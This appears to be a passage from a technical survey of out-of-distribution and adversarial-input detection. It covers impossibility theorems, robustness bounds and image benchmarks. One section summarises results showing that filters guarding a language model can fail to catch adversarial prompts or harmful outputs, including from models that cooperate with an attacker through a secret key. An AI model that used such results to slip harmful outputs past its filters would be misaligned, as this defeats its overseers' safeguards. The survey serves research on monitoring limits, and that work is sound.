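The proof for non-overlapping domains relies on the limited hypothesis space. Garov and Chaudhuri show that a more flexible detector does not solve the problem, even if the algorithm can return any set of accepted inputs. They also relax the definition of learnability from uniform to non-uniform. Uniform learnability means that a number of training inputs fixed in advance is enough to reach a given accuracy, with a given confidence, in every domain. Under non-uniform learnability, the algorithm can decide from the data when to stop collecting. It must eventually stop, but it may need far more inputs in some domains than in others, as engineers might need more recordings in a larger factory.

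Their no-free-lunch theorem rules out uniform learnability when the domain space is too rich. To see how the proof works, suppose there are 300 types of machine. Any 200 of them could be the ordinary ones, all equally common, and the other 100 are OOD. A training set of 100 ordinary inputs includes at most 100 of the ordinary types. The types missing from it therefore include at least 100 ordinary ones and all 100 OOD ones, and nothing in the data distinguishes the two groups.

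If the detector accepts all the unseen types, it misses every OOD input and its risk is $\pi$. If it flags them all, it stops for at least half of the ordinary inputs, and its risk is at least $(1-\pi)/2$. Flagging some and accepting others is no better on average over the possible factories. In at least one factory, then, its expected risk is at least

$$\min\{\pi,\ (1-\pi)/2\}.$$

Training on 1,000 inputs would reveal nearly all 200 ordinary types, but the same argument then works with 3,000 types. The theorem applies whenever an unlimited number of types can be split in this way and the ordinary and OOD types can each have any probabilities. When at most a third of the inputs are OOD, the bound equals $\pi$, the risk of a detector that never flags anything, so no training method can guarantee a lower risk over the whole space.

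Non-uniform learnability can also fail, even if ordinary and OOD inputs never overlap. Suppose ordinary heights are spread evenly over $[0,1]$ in metres, and an algorithm almost always stops after drawing at most 1,000 of them. In a second world, an interval one-millionth of a metre wide contains no ordinary heights, its probability having been moved elsewhere, and all the OOD inputs are at a single height $y$ inside it. A sample of 1,000 from the first world misses the interval with probability 99.9%, and the algorithm then returns the same detector in both worlds. If this detector accepts $y$, it misses every OOD input in the second world.

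To be safe, the algorithm must usually flag $y$. But $y$ could have been any height, so it must usually flag every height, including in the original world, where they are all ordinary. More exactly, suppose that its expected risk never exceeds $\lambda$. It can then accept each height with probability at most about $\lambda/\pi$, so its false-alarm rate in the original world is at least about $1-\lambda/\pi$. This gives

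$$\lambda \ge (1-\pi)\left(1-\frac{\lambda}{\pi}\right), \quad\text{which rearranges to}\quad \lambda \ge \pi(1-\pi).$$

If 10% of inputs are OOD, the bound is 9%, compared with the 10% risk of never flagging any input. Collecting more data does not help, because however much the algorithm uses, the gap might be narrower still. The construction also disproves an earlier conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable if the hypothesis space is simple enough for supervised learning and contains a good detector for every domain. The counterexample needs only detectors that accept all of $[0,1]$ except one point, which have a VC dimension of 1.

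### Perfect knowledge of ordinary inputs

All these results concern finite training sets, but detection can fail even when the detector knows the ordinary distribution exactly. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove that, apart from degenerate cases, every score such a detector could use does no better than chance against some OOD distributions. A score reduces a complicated input to one number, so an OOD distribution can rearrange probability among inputs that have the same number and leave the distribution of scores unchanged.

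In their example, an ordinary input is a pair of independent readings $(x_1,x_2)$, such as a machine's temperature and vibration relative to their averages, each following the standard bell curve. The density of a pair depends only on its distance from $(0,0)$. The OOD inputs are made by flipping the sign of the second reading whenever the two have opposite signs, so that $(0.6,-0.8)$ becomes $(0.6,0.8)$. Temperature and vibration are then always both above average or both below. The flip doesn't change a pair's distance from $(0,0)$, so a detector that scores by density has an AUROC of 0.5 against these inputs.

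A detector that checks whether the signs agree would reach 0.75, the most any detector could reach, because half of the ordinary pairs also have matching signs. But to choose this detector, the designer would have to suspect that such machines might appear. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it makes little sense to compare detectors without specifying which OOD distributions matter.

A better model of ordinary inputs does not always make a better detector, either. Zhang and colleagues treated one trained image generator as the true ordinary distribution, so they knew its exact densities, and trained a second generator on 40,000 of its images. With photographs of celebrities as the OOD inputs, detection using the exact densities had an AUROC of 0.96, and detection using the second generator's less accurate densities had an AUROC of 0.98.

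But they doubt that overlap explains the well-known failures of density scores on image benchmarks. They argue that a distribution of animals and vehicles would probably never produce a house number, though they admit that nobody can test this. They blame model errors, which can be tiny. Suppose there are a million equally likely ordinary images and 100 OOD ones, and a model wrongly gives the OOD images 0.01% of the total probability. The model would still generate an ordinary image 9,999 times in 10,000. But each OOD image would be more probable than any ordinary one, so the density score would rank every OOD image as more familiar.

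Statisticians had met a related limit in goodness-of-fit tests, which judge whether a whole sample fits a stated distribution. Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, describes each departure from the stated distribution by a direction and a size. Let $a$ be a test's false-alarm rate and $r_i$ its recall for a departure of size at most $K$ in direction $i$. Over any set of mutually perpendicular directions,

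$$\sum_i (r_i-a)^2 \le a(1-a)\big(e^{K^2}-1\big).$$

With $a = 5\%$ and $K = 2$, a one-sided test designed for a single direction has a recall of about 64%. The right-hand side of the bound is about 2.55, so no test can reach a recall of 55% in more than ten of the infinitely many perpendicular directions. In nearly all the others, any test's recall is close to the false-alarm rate. A larger sample makes smaller departures detectable, but the same bound applies at every sample size if the departures shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

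Spreading a test's sensitivity evenly doesn't solve the problem. *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected* reports that, as the number of directions grows, even the best possible average power becomes flat compared with that of specialised tests. Janssen advises statisticians to find out which departures their tests are most sensitive to and to choose tests accordingly. This advice seems to apply even more to a detector, which usually has to assess each input on its own.

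### One bound for the whole stack

The theorems on learnability place no restriction on how the algorithm works. It could train many detectors, including some that catch the others' mistakes, and combine their outputs by any rule, but the result would still be a single set of accepted inputs. If all the detectors learn from the same ordinary data and half the inputs are OOD, the algorithm's worst-case risk over all non-overlapping domains is at least 25%, however many detectors it uses.

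Some detectors might flag the object 1.5 metres tall while others accept it. But the stack must either stop the robot or let it continue, and the training data do not determine which is right, so no arrangement of detectors can guarantee a risk below the bound.

Zhang and colleagues raise the regress objection against detectors built from classifiers. A similar limit applies to the model a detector guards. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) states that generalising beyond the training distribution is impossible without assumptions about the task. It looks for assumptions weak enough to hold approximately in real problems but strong enough to improve performance. Designers of detectors also need such assumptions, though not necessarily the same ones.

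The bound counts every accepted OOD input as an error, even one the model handles well, so the stack may do less harm than the bound suggests. The bound also assumes training only on ordinary data, so it may not hold if the engineers add pictures of unusual machines to the training data.

### Worst cases and favourable conditions

An impossibility theorem of this type shows only that every algorithm does badly in some domain. In the proofs, we fix the algorithm first and then find a domain where it does badly, as if an opponent had designed the factory after studying the detector. The proofs don't imply that actual factories are like this. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) accordingly limits its summary of the theorems to "distribution-free settings", where we make no assumptions about which domains are possible. Garov and Chaudhuri suspect that detectors work reasonably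 well in practice because real data have helpful properties, and that an analysis of average cases would give more positive results.

They identify several properties that make detection learnable:

| Assumption about every possible domain | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap wider than a known distance $\tau$ | Yes | Yes, if the ordinary inputs also have a known maximum spread |
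| No overlap, and either the ordinary or the OOD density varies smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the ordinary inputs also have a known maximum spread |
| No overlap, and a convex ordinary region | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| No overlap, a convex ordinary region and an ordinary distribution with a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions |

If the gap between ordinary and OOD inputs is known, the algorithm can accept every input within $\tau$ of some training input and flag the rest. It never accepts an OOD input, and its false-alarm rate falls as the training set grows. Smoothness has a similar effect, because if the density of OOD inputs is zero wherever ordinary inputs occur and cannot rise abruptly, only a few OOD inputs can lie very close to ordinary ones.

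A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If the ordinary region is convex, a detector can safely accept everything that lies between training inputs. This works in one dimension, but in two dimensions the ordinary inputs might lie almost entirely on a circle. A polygon whose corners are training inputs on the circle contains almost none of the circle, however many corners it has, so the detector would keep flagging ordinary inputs.

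These assumptions can lead to opposite results for the object 1.5 metres tall. If the designer assumes a gap of 0.4 metres, the detector flags the object, because the nearest training input is about 0.5 metres away, but a detector based on convexity accepts it, because it lies between the trays and the presses. Both detectors come with a proof and fit the training data perfectly, so the designer has to know something about the factory to choose between them.

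One of Fang and colleagues' other favourable conditions rules out ordinary inputs that are too rare. The density of an even mixture of ordinary and OOD inputs must stay between $1/b$ and $b$ throughout the input space. The hypothesis space must also have limited complexity and contain a perfect detector for every domain. With heights in metres and $b = 10$, objects between 1 and 2 metres would have to make up at least 20% of ordinary inputs if they were ordinary at all. A sample of 30 ordinary inputs would contain none of them with probability $0.8^{30}$, or about 0.1%, so a sample of that size from the factory would be enough to dismiss world A.

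Another condition applies when only finitely many ordinary distributions are possible and the input space is bounded. Detection is then learnable exactly when each ordinary distribution has a single detector that is nearly optimal both for its ordinary inputs and for every OOD distribution that might accompany it. Fang and colleagues argue that assuming finitely many distributions suits practice because developers work with a limited number of datasets.

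Some of the positive results are weaker than they look. For non-overlapping domains, a large enough neural network makes detection learnable if the number of possible inputs is finite, as it is for digital images. But there are about $10^{1888}$ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, and the argument about machine types still applies to any training set smaller than a third of that number. The guarantee for a known gap also weakens quickly as the number of dimensions grows. Garov and Chaudhuri's proof divides the space into small cubes and requires training inputs to fall in the important ones. If the ordinary inputs spread over ten times the width of the gap, there can be up to 20 cubes in one dimension, 800 in two and about $10^{18}$ in ten. That many samples would be enough, but real images might need far fewer.

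Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable when OOD images differ clearly from ordinary ones in both content and style, as the open emergency exit does. They leave open when it is learnable for OOD inputs that closely resemble ordinary ones, such as the machine that looks like a conveyor belt. They also conclude that we should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

We cannot tell from ordinary data that the gap exists, because its width also depends on the OOD inputs. The width depends on how we measure distance too, and raw pixels are a poor measure, as the jacket and the blade showed. Designers often measure distance in a trained network's features instead, where a suitable network may separate the two kinds of input. But if those features barely distinguish the new machine from a belt, the gap disappears, and we cannot detect this from the training data.

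## What theorems say about detecting adversarial inputs

Designers of OOD detectors have no description of the unfamiliar inputs, but they often have a partial description of adversarial inputs. An attacker who wants to escape notice usually changes an ordinary input only slightly. For example, a few dots of paint on a press might lead a factory's vision system to label it a conveyor belt, although any worker would still see a press. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that flagging such inputs is only slightly easier than labelling them correctly, if we set aside computing time.

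### Robust risk with and without abstention

Let $x$ be an ordinary input with correct label $y$, and let $d$ measure the distance between inputs. The attacker may replace $x$ with any $\hat x$ within distance $\epsilon$. A classifier's ordinary risk is the share of unaltered inputs it mislabels. Its robust risk is the share of inputs for which the attacker can find at least one version that it mislabels:

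$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv}}(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[f(\hat x)\neq y\ \text{ for some }\hat x\text{ with }d(x,\hat x)\le\epsilon\big]$$

Robust accuracy is one minus this, and it can be far below ordinary accuracy. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, includes a conventionally trained network that correctly labels 94.78% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. The network's robust accuracy is zero if an attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which researchers write as $\epsilon = 8/255$.

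Now let $F$ be a classifier that can also abstain, so that its output is either a label or $\bot$. Tramèr defines its robust risk as

$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(F)=\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[F(x)\neq y,\ \text{ or }F(\hat x)\notin\{y,\bot\}\text{ for some }\hat x\text{ with }d(x,\hat x)\le\epsilon\big]$$

$F$ may therefore abstain on an altered input, but it has to label the unaltered one correctly, so abstaining on everything does not help. Suppose that, out of 100 unaltered photographs, $F$ mislabels 3 and abstains on 2, and that an attacker can get a wrong label for 15 of the others. $F$'s robust risk is then 20%.

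### From a detector to a classifier

Suppose that $F$ has ordinary risk $\alpha$ and robust risk $\beta$ at distance $\epsilon$. Tramèr shows how to turn it into a classifier $g$ that never abstains, with ordinary risk at most $\alpha$ and robust risk at most $\beta$ at distance $\epsilon/2$. Given an input $\hat x$, which an attacker may have altered, $g$ works as follows:

1. Run $F$ on $\hat x$. If $F$ returns a label, return the same label.
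2. If $F$ abstains, search for an input $x'$ within distance $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ on which $F$ does not abstain, and return its label.
3. If there is no such input, return a random label.

A small example shows why this works. Suppose the inputs are points on a line, and the only ordinary ones are 0, a press, and 5, a lathe. $F$ returns "press" for inputs less than 1 away from 0, returns "lathe" for inputs less than 1 away from 5, and abstains on the rest. With $\epsilon = 4$, an attacker who starts from 0 can reach any point from $-4$ to 4. $F$ returns "lathe" only for inputs greater than 4, so the attacker can make $F$ abstain but cannot obtain a wrong label. The same is true for an attacker who starts from 5, so $F$ has zero robust risk at distance 4.

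By the theorem, $g$ should have a robust risk of zero at distance 2. If the attacker moves the press from 0 to 2, $F$ abstains, so $g$ searches between 0 and 4. In this range, $F$ labels only the inputs below 1, which are all presses, so $g$ correctly returns "press". If the attacker could move the press to 2.5, $g$ would search between 0.5 and 4.5, where it could find a press or a lathe and might return either label.

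The general proof uses the triangle inequality, which states that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Take any ordinary input $x$ on which $F$ is robust at distance $\epsilon$, and any $\hat x$ within $\epsilon/2$ of it. If $F$ labels $\hat x$, the label is correct, because $\hat x$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If $F$ abstains, any $x'$ that the search finds satisfies

$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le \frac{\epsilon}{2}+\frac{\epsilon}{2}=\epsilon,$$

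so $F$ labels $x'$ correctly too. The search cannot come back empty, because $x$ itself is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and $F$ labels it. Hence $g$ is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$ wherever $F$ is robust at distance $\epsilon$. On unaltered inputs, $g$ copies every label that $F$ gives, so its ordinary risk is no higher.

Tramèr points out that engineers have long used the same argument for error-correcting codes. Suppose we send one bit as either 000 or 111. If noise flips one or two of the three digits, the receiver gets neither codeword and knows that an error occurred. Choosing the nearest codeword corrects one flipped digit, so 010 becomes 000, but it gives the wrong answer when two digits are flipped. The code can therefore detect two errors but correct only one. Ordinary inputs correspond to codewords, and the attacker's alteration corresponds to noise.

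The converse also holds. From a classifier $f$ with robust risk $\beta$ at distance $\epsilon/2$, we can build an $F$ with robust risk at most $\beta$ at distance $\epsilon$. $F$ runs $f$ on $\hat x$ and searches for an input within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ that $f$ labels differently. It abstains if it finds one and otherwise returns $f$'s label. On the line, let $f$ return "press" below 2.5 and "lathe" from 2.5 upwards. With $\epsilon = 4$, $F$ labels inputs below 0.5 as presses and those from 4.5 upwards as lathes, and abstains in between.

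To see why the converse holds, suppose $F$ gives a wrong label to some $\hat x$ within $\epsilon$ of $x$. Then $f$ gives the same wrong label to everything within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$, including the point halfway between $\hat x$ and $x$, which is also within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$. So $f$ was not robust on $x$. Tramèr states this result for every measure of distance, but the proof needs a halfway point, which exists for the usual distances between images but not for some other metrics.

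Unlike the first theorem's construction, the converse's also lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. $F$ abstains on any input with a close neighbour that $f$ labels differently, so the accuracy of $F$ on unaltered inputs falls to the robust accuracy of $f$.

Known limits on robust classifiers now carry over to detectors, provided that they hold however much computing time the classifier has. For some tasks, for instance, every classifier with a low ordinary risk must have a high robust risk at some distance $\epsilon$. A classifier that can abstain must then have an equally high robust risk at distance $2\epsilon$. (Tramèr's article prints $\epsilon/2$ at this point, but the theorem gives $2\epsilon$.)

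### Checking published claims

The classifier $g$ is far too slow to use. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, and if each can change by up to 4 in either direction, the search covers about $10^{2931}$ images. Tramèr instead uses the theorem to judge whether claims about detectors are plausible.

If a paper reported a classifier with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 4/255$, reviewers would be suspicious, because the best known figure at that distance without extra training images was about 79%. If a second paper reported 90% robust accuracy at $8/255$ for a classifier that can abstain, its result would imply that a classifier like the first exists, though not necessarily one that runs in a practical amount of time. The second claim sounds more believable because abstaining seems easy.

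Tramèr examined 14 published detectors in this way. When a paper gave only separate error rates, he added the false-alarm rate, the miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate to get an upper bound on the robust risk. The reported rates for one CIFAR-10 detector were 20%, 19% and 5%, which give a robust accuracy of at least 56% at a Euclidean distance of 4. This implies a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at a distance of 2, where the best known classifier reached 10%. The Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues implied a robust accuracy of at least 81% at $10/255$, where the best known figure was 59%.

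Twelve of the 14 detectors implied classifiers more robust than any then known, though sometimes by a small margin, such as 7% against 5%. But none of the 14 articles claimed a breakthrough in classification. One even reported good results on handwritten digits when the attacker could change an image by more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class. This is like setting $\epsilon$ above 5 on the line, where the attacker can turn the press into the lathe.

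Tramèr's main explanation is that most of these researchers tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, not against attackers who knew about the detector. Such attackers later broke several of the detectors. The theorem alone does not prove the claims false, since unlimited computing time might make robust classification much easier. Tramèr doubts that it would, but says nobody knows. His evidence is that on one artificial task, more robust classifiers provably need more data, however much computing they use. On CIFAR-10, too, the difficulty seems to lie in generalising from the training photographs, since existing methods already reach 100% robust accuracy on those.

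The factor of two also appears in certified defences, whose designers prove a minimum robust accuracy instead of measuring it with attacks. The best certified classifier that Tramèr considered had a robust accuracy of 39% at $4/255$, and a certified detector had 37% at $8/255$. For a classifier at $8/255$ and a detector at $16/255$, the figures were 33% and 32%. The results in each pair agree closely, but there are only two pairs. Tramèr also cautions that the theorem is less informative here, because extra computing time plausibly does make certification easier.

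Robust classifiers have improved since then, but not enough to make the boldest claims plausible. At $8/255$ on CIFAR-10, the best 2021 classifiers on RobustBench have robust accuracies of roughly 64–67%. The current best has 73.71% and was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found no robust CIFAR-10 classifier in the catalogue from after 2024, so this record is not very recent. The 81% implied by the Mahalanobis detector at $10/255$ is still higher than today's best at $8/255$, even though robust accuracy can only fall as the distance grows. Another detector from the survey implied 80% at $13/255$.

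### One factor of two for any number of detectors

The theorem also applies to a stack of detectors, since a classifier guarded by a stack is itself a classifier that can abstain. If a classifier guarded by ten detectors has a robust accuracy of 90% at $8/255$, there is a slow classifier with the same robust accuracy at $4/255$. The factor of two stays the same however many detectors are added. On the line, no classifier can be robust at distance 2.5, because an input at 2.5 might have started as either the press or the lathe, so the theorem implies that no stack can be robust at distance 5.

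The theorem gives a precise sense in which a detector moves the problem. A good detector can make up for a fragile classifier, but the two together could then be used to label photographs correctly after alterations half as large as those the detector handles. Building the detector therefore involves most of the work of building a robust classifier. The theorem does not show that this work is impossible, and people easily recognise slightly altered photographs, which suggests that robust classifiers can exist.

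One of several loopholes is the factor of two itself, which can be valuable. Around 2021, the best classifiers trained without extra photographs had a robust accuracy of about 79% at $4/255$ and 65% at $8/255$. By the converse theorem, abstention could raise robust accuracy at $8/255$ to 79%, but the stack would then fail to label about 21% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with about 12% for the original classifier.

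Another limit of Tramèr's theorem is computing time. The robot has to react quickly, so it can't replace a fast detector with a classifier that searches $10^{2931}$ images. A shortcut might sometimes find a nearby input that $F$ labels, and any such input would do, but nothing guarantees that it will. Researchers have also constructed artificial tasks on which learning a robust classifier is computationally infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. The theorem does not rule out a fast detector for these tasks, because the detector would imply only a slow classifier.

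The theorem also requires a bound on the attacker's changes, measured by a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. This excludes stickers and other patches if we measure a change by the size of the patch. Two small stickers in opposite corners of a photograph are each a small change, but a single patch covering both would be almost as large as the photograph. More importantly for the factory, a new kind of machine differs from a press by more than a small change, so the theorem does not show that recognising the machine as new is as hard as working safely around it.

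### Detection and mitigation

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, consider an attacker whose inputs may be arbitrarily far from ordinary ones. A trainer publishes a model $f$ and may keep some information private. The attacker studies $f$ and submits a batch of inputs, which the defender can flag. If it does not flag the batch, the defender accepts $f$'s answers in defence by detection, and gives its own answers in defence by mitigation. All parties have limited computing time and can draw a limited number of labelled samples.

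A defence has to meet three conditions. For a small error rate $\eta$, and with high probability:

- **Correctness:** $f$ errs on at most a share $\eta$ of ordinary inputs.
- **Completeness:** the defender does not flag a batch of ordinary inputs.
- **Soundness:** the defender flags the batch, or at most a share $\eta$ of the answers are wrong. The answers are $f$'s in defence by detection and the defender's own in defence by mitigation.

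Gluch and Goldwasser prove that, for any classification task, defence by detection is possible exactly when defence by mitigation is. A defender with a working detector can mitigate by returning $f$'s answers along with the detector's output. Conversely, a detector can run a mitigating defender and compare its answers with $f$'s. It flags the batch if the mitigating defender does, or if the two sets of answers differ on more than a fraction $4\eta$ of the inputs.

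With $\eta = 1\%$ and batches of 1,000 inputs, $f$ and the mitigating defender will usually each make at most 20 errors on an ordinary batch. They then differ on at most 40 inputs, so the detector does not flag the batch. If an attacker finds a batch on which $f$ makes more than 70 errors, and the answers still differ on at most 40 inputs, the mitigating defender must make more than 30 of the same errors, which soundness makes unlikely. This detector is somewhat weaker because it tolerates an error rate of $7\eta$ instead of $\eta$, but we can compensate by starting with a smaller $\eta$.

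Unlike Tramèr's construction, this one is fast whenever the original defence is. But the mitigating defender may still flag batches, so the construction does not turn a detector into a classifier that always answers. It also does not prove that either defence exists for a given task. Gluch and Goldwasser cite a 2020 result for a setting nearly equivalent to defence by detection. In that setting, a defence against arbitrary inputs exists if the possible labelling rules have a finite VC dimension and the learner can abstain. This is consistent with the impossibility theorems for OOD detection, because the defender only has to catch wrong answers, not every unfamiliar input, and can examine a whole batch at once.

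The equivalence relies on each input having exactly one correct label, so that two correct answers always agree. In generative tasks, such as writing a summary, two good answers usually differ, and a detector that flagged every difference would flag almost every input. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task for which mitigation is possible but detection is not.

Each input in this task has a difficulty level $k$, and a valid answer to it is itself an input of level at least $k+\sqrt{k}$, rounded down. A model trained on $K$ samples can answer inputs only up to about level $K$. An attacker can therefore start with an easy input and keep feeding the model its own answers until it fails. If $K = 10{,}000$, this takes roughly 200 rounds. The attacker then encrypts the input the model failed on. Half of all ordinary inputs are also encrypted, so a detector cannot identify this one as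 unusually hard.

The mitigating defender collects on the order of $\sqrt{K}$ new samples, about 100 here, and uses them to answer slightly harder inputs than the published model can. The attacker, who has far fewer than $K$ samples, cannot produce inputs harder than those. The defender does not need to measure how hard each input is. By contrast, no detector works, even if it is allowed many more samples than the trainer used, and neither does a stack of detectors within that limit.

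The proof assumes that certain cryptographic tools exist, including unforgeable signatures and encryption that allows computation on encrypted data. The task is artificial, and there is no evidence that ordinary text generation resembles it. Gluch and Goldwasser also describe a similar task in which the defender needs extra computing time rather than extra samples. Both examples refute the assumption that recognising a dangerous input is always easier than responding to it well.

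### Filters weaker than the model

Developers often guard a large language model with a smaller, faster filter that checks each prompt before the model receives it. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that this approach fails for some models. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a language model and a similarly fast source of adversarial prompts that make this model produce harmful outputs. No filter significantly faster than the model can distinguish these adversarial prompts from the harmless ones.

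The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are puzzles that can be created quickly but cannot be solved without a set amount of computing time. The filter may experiment with the model while the filter is being trained, but it lacks full access to the model's internal workings in use. The theorem does not obviously apply to a detector that reads the model's activations, as the Mahalanobis score does, because such a detector benefits from the model's own computation. It does apply to a stack of external filters if their combined running time is well below the model's.

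Two related theorems cover every filter that runs in polynomial time, even one slower than the model. They need weaker cryptographic assumptions, but they require the model to cooperate with the attacker. In one theorem, the model and the attacker share a secret key, and in the other, the attacker uses a public key associated with the model. Ball and colleagues also show that filters that may rewrite a prompt instead of rejecting it can fail, provided that a model's text can be marked in a way that survives the permitted edits.

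Filters that check the model's outputs face a similar limit. Ball and colleagues show that for every language model, there is a second model with a similar running time, and a standard of harm under which the second model's outputs are harmful, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's. This holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model, again assuming that time-lock puzzles exist. But they choose the standard of harm together with the second model, and the filter has no direct access to it. The theorem is therefore relevant to outputs whose harm is hard to recognise, such as a business plan with subtle side effects. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that an output filter is easy to build if harm is easy to recognise from the text.

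These theorems all prove that models with undetectable failures exist, but not that any model in use is one of them. Ball and colleagues concede that their models may behave in contrived ways, but argue that contrived weaknesses have mattered before. In 2016, an attacker used a flaw that had seemed theoretical to steal over 60 million dollars from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. This is a good reason not to treat a filter as a guarantee, but we can't estimate from it how often filters fail.

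Ball and colleagues also use a version of the regress argument to explain why they study weaker filters. If a filter is as powerful as the model, they argue, we have to ask how to align the filter, and if we can trust it, we might as well use it in place of the model. The second point is less persuasive than the first, because a filter that judges prompts reliably may still be unable to do the model's job.

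## Benchmark experiments on kinds of shift the detector never saw

Worst-case theorems do not establish how well detectors perform on realistic inputs. Benchmark experiments measure this with real photographs, texts and games. The results depend heavily on how researchers chose the unfamiliar inputs and whether they used similar inputs to build the detector.

### Tuning on known outliers

Suppose the engineers have 1,000 photographs of forklifts, which did not appear in the robot's simulation. They use 500 to choose the detector's settings, such as which layer of the network to read and where to put the threshold. They then test the detector on the other 500, and it flags 495. This shows that the detector can recognise forklifts, but a detector that had only learned to detect forks would have done equally well, and would miss a new machine without forks.

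Some influential early work used outliers in this way. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) points out that the original Mahalanobis detector combined distances from several layers of the network, and that Lee and colleagues used OOD samples to choose each layer's weight.

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, measured how much such tests can overstate a detector's accuracy. Each experiment combined three image collections: one of ordinary images, one of outliers for fitting the detector, and one of different outliers for testing it. Half the test images were ordinary, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They tested each method on 308 such combinations.

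A network trained to separate ordinary images from one collection of outliers was almost perfect on new images from the same two collections. When the outliers came from a third collection, its average accuracy fell to 68%. When set to accept nearly all the ordinary images, it flagged only slightly more than a third of these new outliers. In general, the more freely a method could adapt to the outliers used to fit it, the more a test with only two collections overstated its accuracy.

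Methods with less freedom to fit their training data lost less accuracy, but none was reliable on larger and more varied images. ODIN, which rescales the softmax and slightly alters each input before applying a threshold, did best, with an average accuracy below 80%. An autoencoder was nearly perfect when the ordinary images were handwritten digits but much worse when they were complex photographs. Shafaei and colleagues also found that the autoencoder's reconstruction error on an outlier could be unusually low as well as unusually high, so they flagged both.

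Density scores failed in a more surprising way. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues reported that generative models can give images from outside their training distribution a higher likelihood than images from within it. One explanation, which Li and colleagues summarise, is that some of these models mainly capture correlations between nearby pixels rather than what a picture shows. Smooth images can therefore fit the model well even if their contents are entirely new.

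### Rankings that change with the dataset

If one detector were consistently better than the others, the engineers could at least choose that one. Tajwar and colleagues looked for such a detector by testing several methods under identical conditions on 16 pairs of ordinary and OOD image collections. They trained the same type of network each time and used no OOD images for tuning. They then repeated the experiment with a tenth of the training data. The table gives the number of pairs, out of 16, on which one method had a higher AUROC than another:

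| Comparison | All training data | 10% of training data |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN better than maximum softmax | 14 | 13 |
| Mahalanobis better than maximum softmax | 14 | 7 |
| Mahalanobis better than ODIN | 12 | 3 |

The Mahalanobis score usually won with all the data but usually lost to ODIN with a tenth of it, probably because a covariance matrix takes many examples to estimate. With tuning on OOD images, the Mahalanobis score beat ODIN on 11 pairs with all the data and on 6 with a tenth of it.

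Two artificial datasets show why no ranking of detectors is likely to hold for every kind of shift. In one, the OOD points lie far from the training points and far from the boundary between the classes. The classifier is more confident about them than about ordinary points, so the softmax score has an AUROC of 0, while the distance to the nearest training point has an AUROC of 1. Similarly, a classifier that told presses from lathes by height alone might be more confident that a 10-metre crane was a press than about any real press. In the other dataset, the OOD points lie near the boundary and close to a few stray training points. There, the softmax score has an AUROC of 1 and the distance score has an AUROC of 0.325.

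Reversing a score with an AUROC of 0 would make it perfect, but a designer with only ordinary data has no reason to reverse it. Tajwar and colleagues conclude that OOD detection may be too broad a problem and that researchers should look for narrower settings in which methods perform consistently. This agrees with the theorems, which also require some restriction on the possible shifts.

A detector may flag a shift without identifying its kind. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* compared several detectors' scores on altered versions of familiar photographs and on images of new things, such as butterflies. Each kind of input was fairly easy to tell from ordinary images, but the scores for the different kinds overlapped heavily. This matters for abstention because the robot should continue when the lamps are dimmed but stop when it encounters a new machine. The paper therefore proposes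 recording several measurements for each input instead of one score, and cites a 2024 study by Guille-Escuret and colleagues as evidence that no single score performs well across all regimes.

### New classes and changed appearances

The ordinary and OOD images in these experiments often differ in several ways at once. If the ordinary images are professional photographs of machines and the OOD images are phone snapshots of animals, a detector can do well by recognising phone snapshots. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) introduced a test collection built to remove this shortcut. Its ordinary images came from ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its OOD images came from other classes in the larger collection that contains ImageNet-1K, so that both sets had the same source.

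Most of the work lay in making sure that the new classes were really new. Violas, for example, are hard to distinguish from violins, which are among the 1,000 classes. Nearly every picture labelled "aqualung" shows a scuba diver, another familiar class. After removing such cases, Yang and colleagues had 31,807 images from 637 classes. They tested nine detectors on 13 networks, and some of the average AUROCs were as follows:

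| Detector | New classes from another source | New classes from the same source | New classes against sketches of familiar classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.464 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.760 | 0.648 | 0.307 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.318 |
| ASH-B | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.418 |

Two newer methods are ViM, which combines features with logits, and ASH-B, which reshapes the network's activations. They beat the softmax baseline by four to six percentage points when the new classes came from another source, but this advantage disappeared when the source was the same. No detector beat the baseline by even one point on ImageNet-OOD. Much of the apparent progress may therefore have come from recognising that the photographs had a different source.

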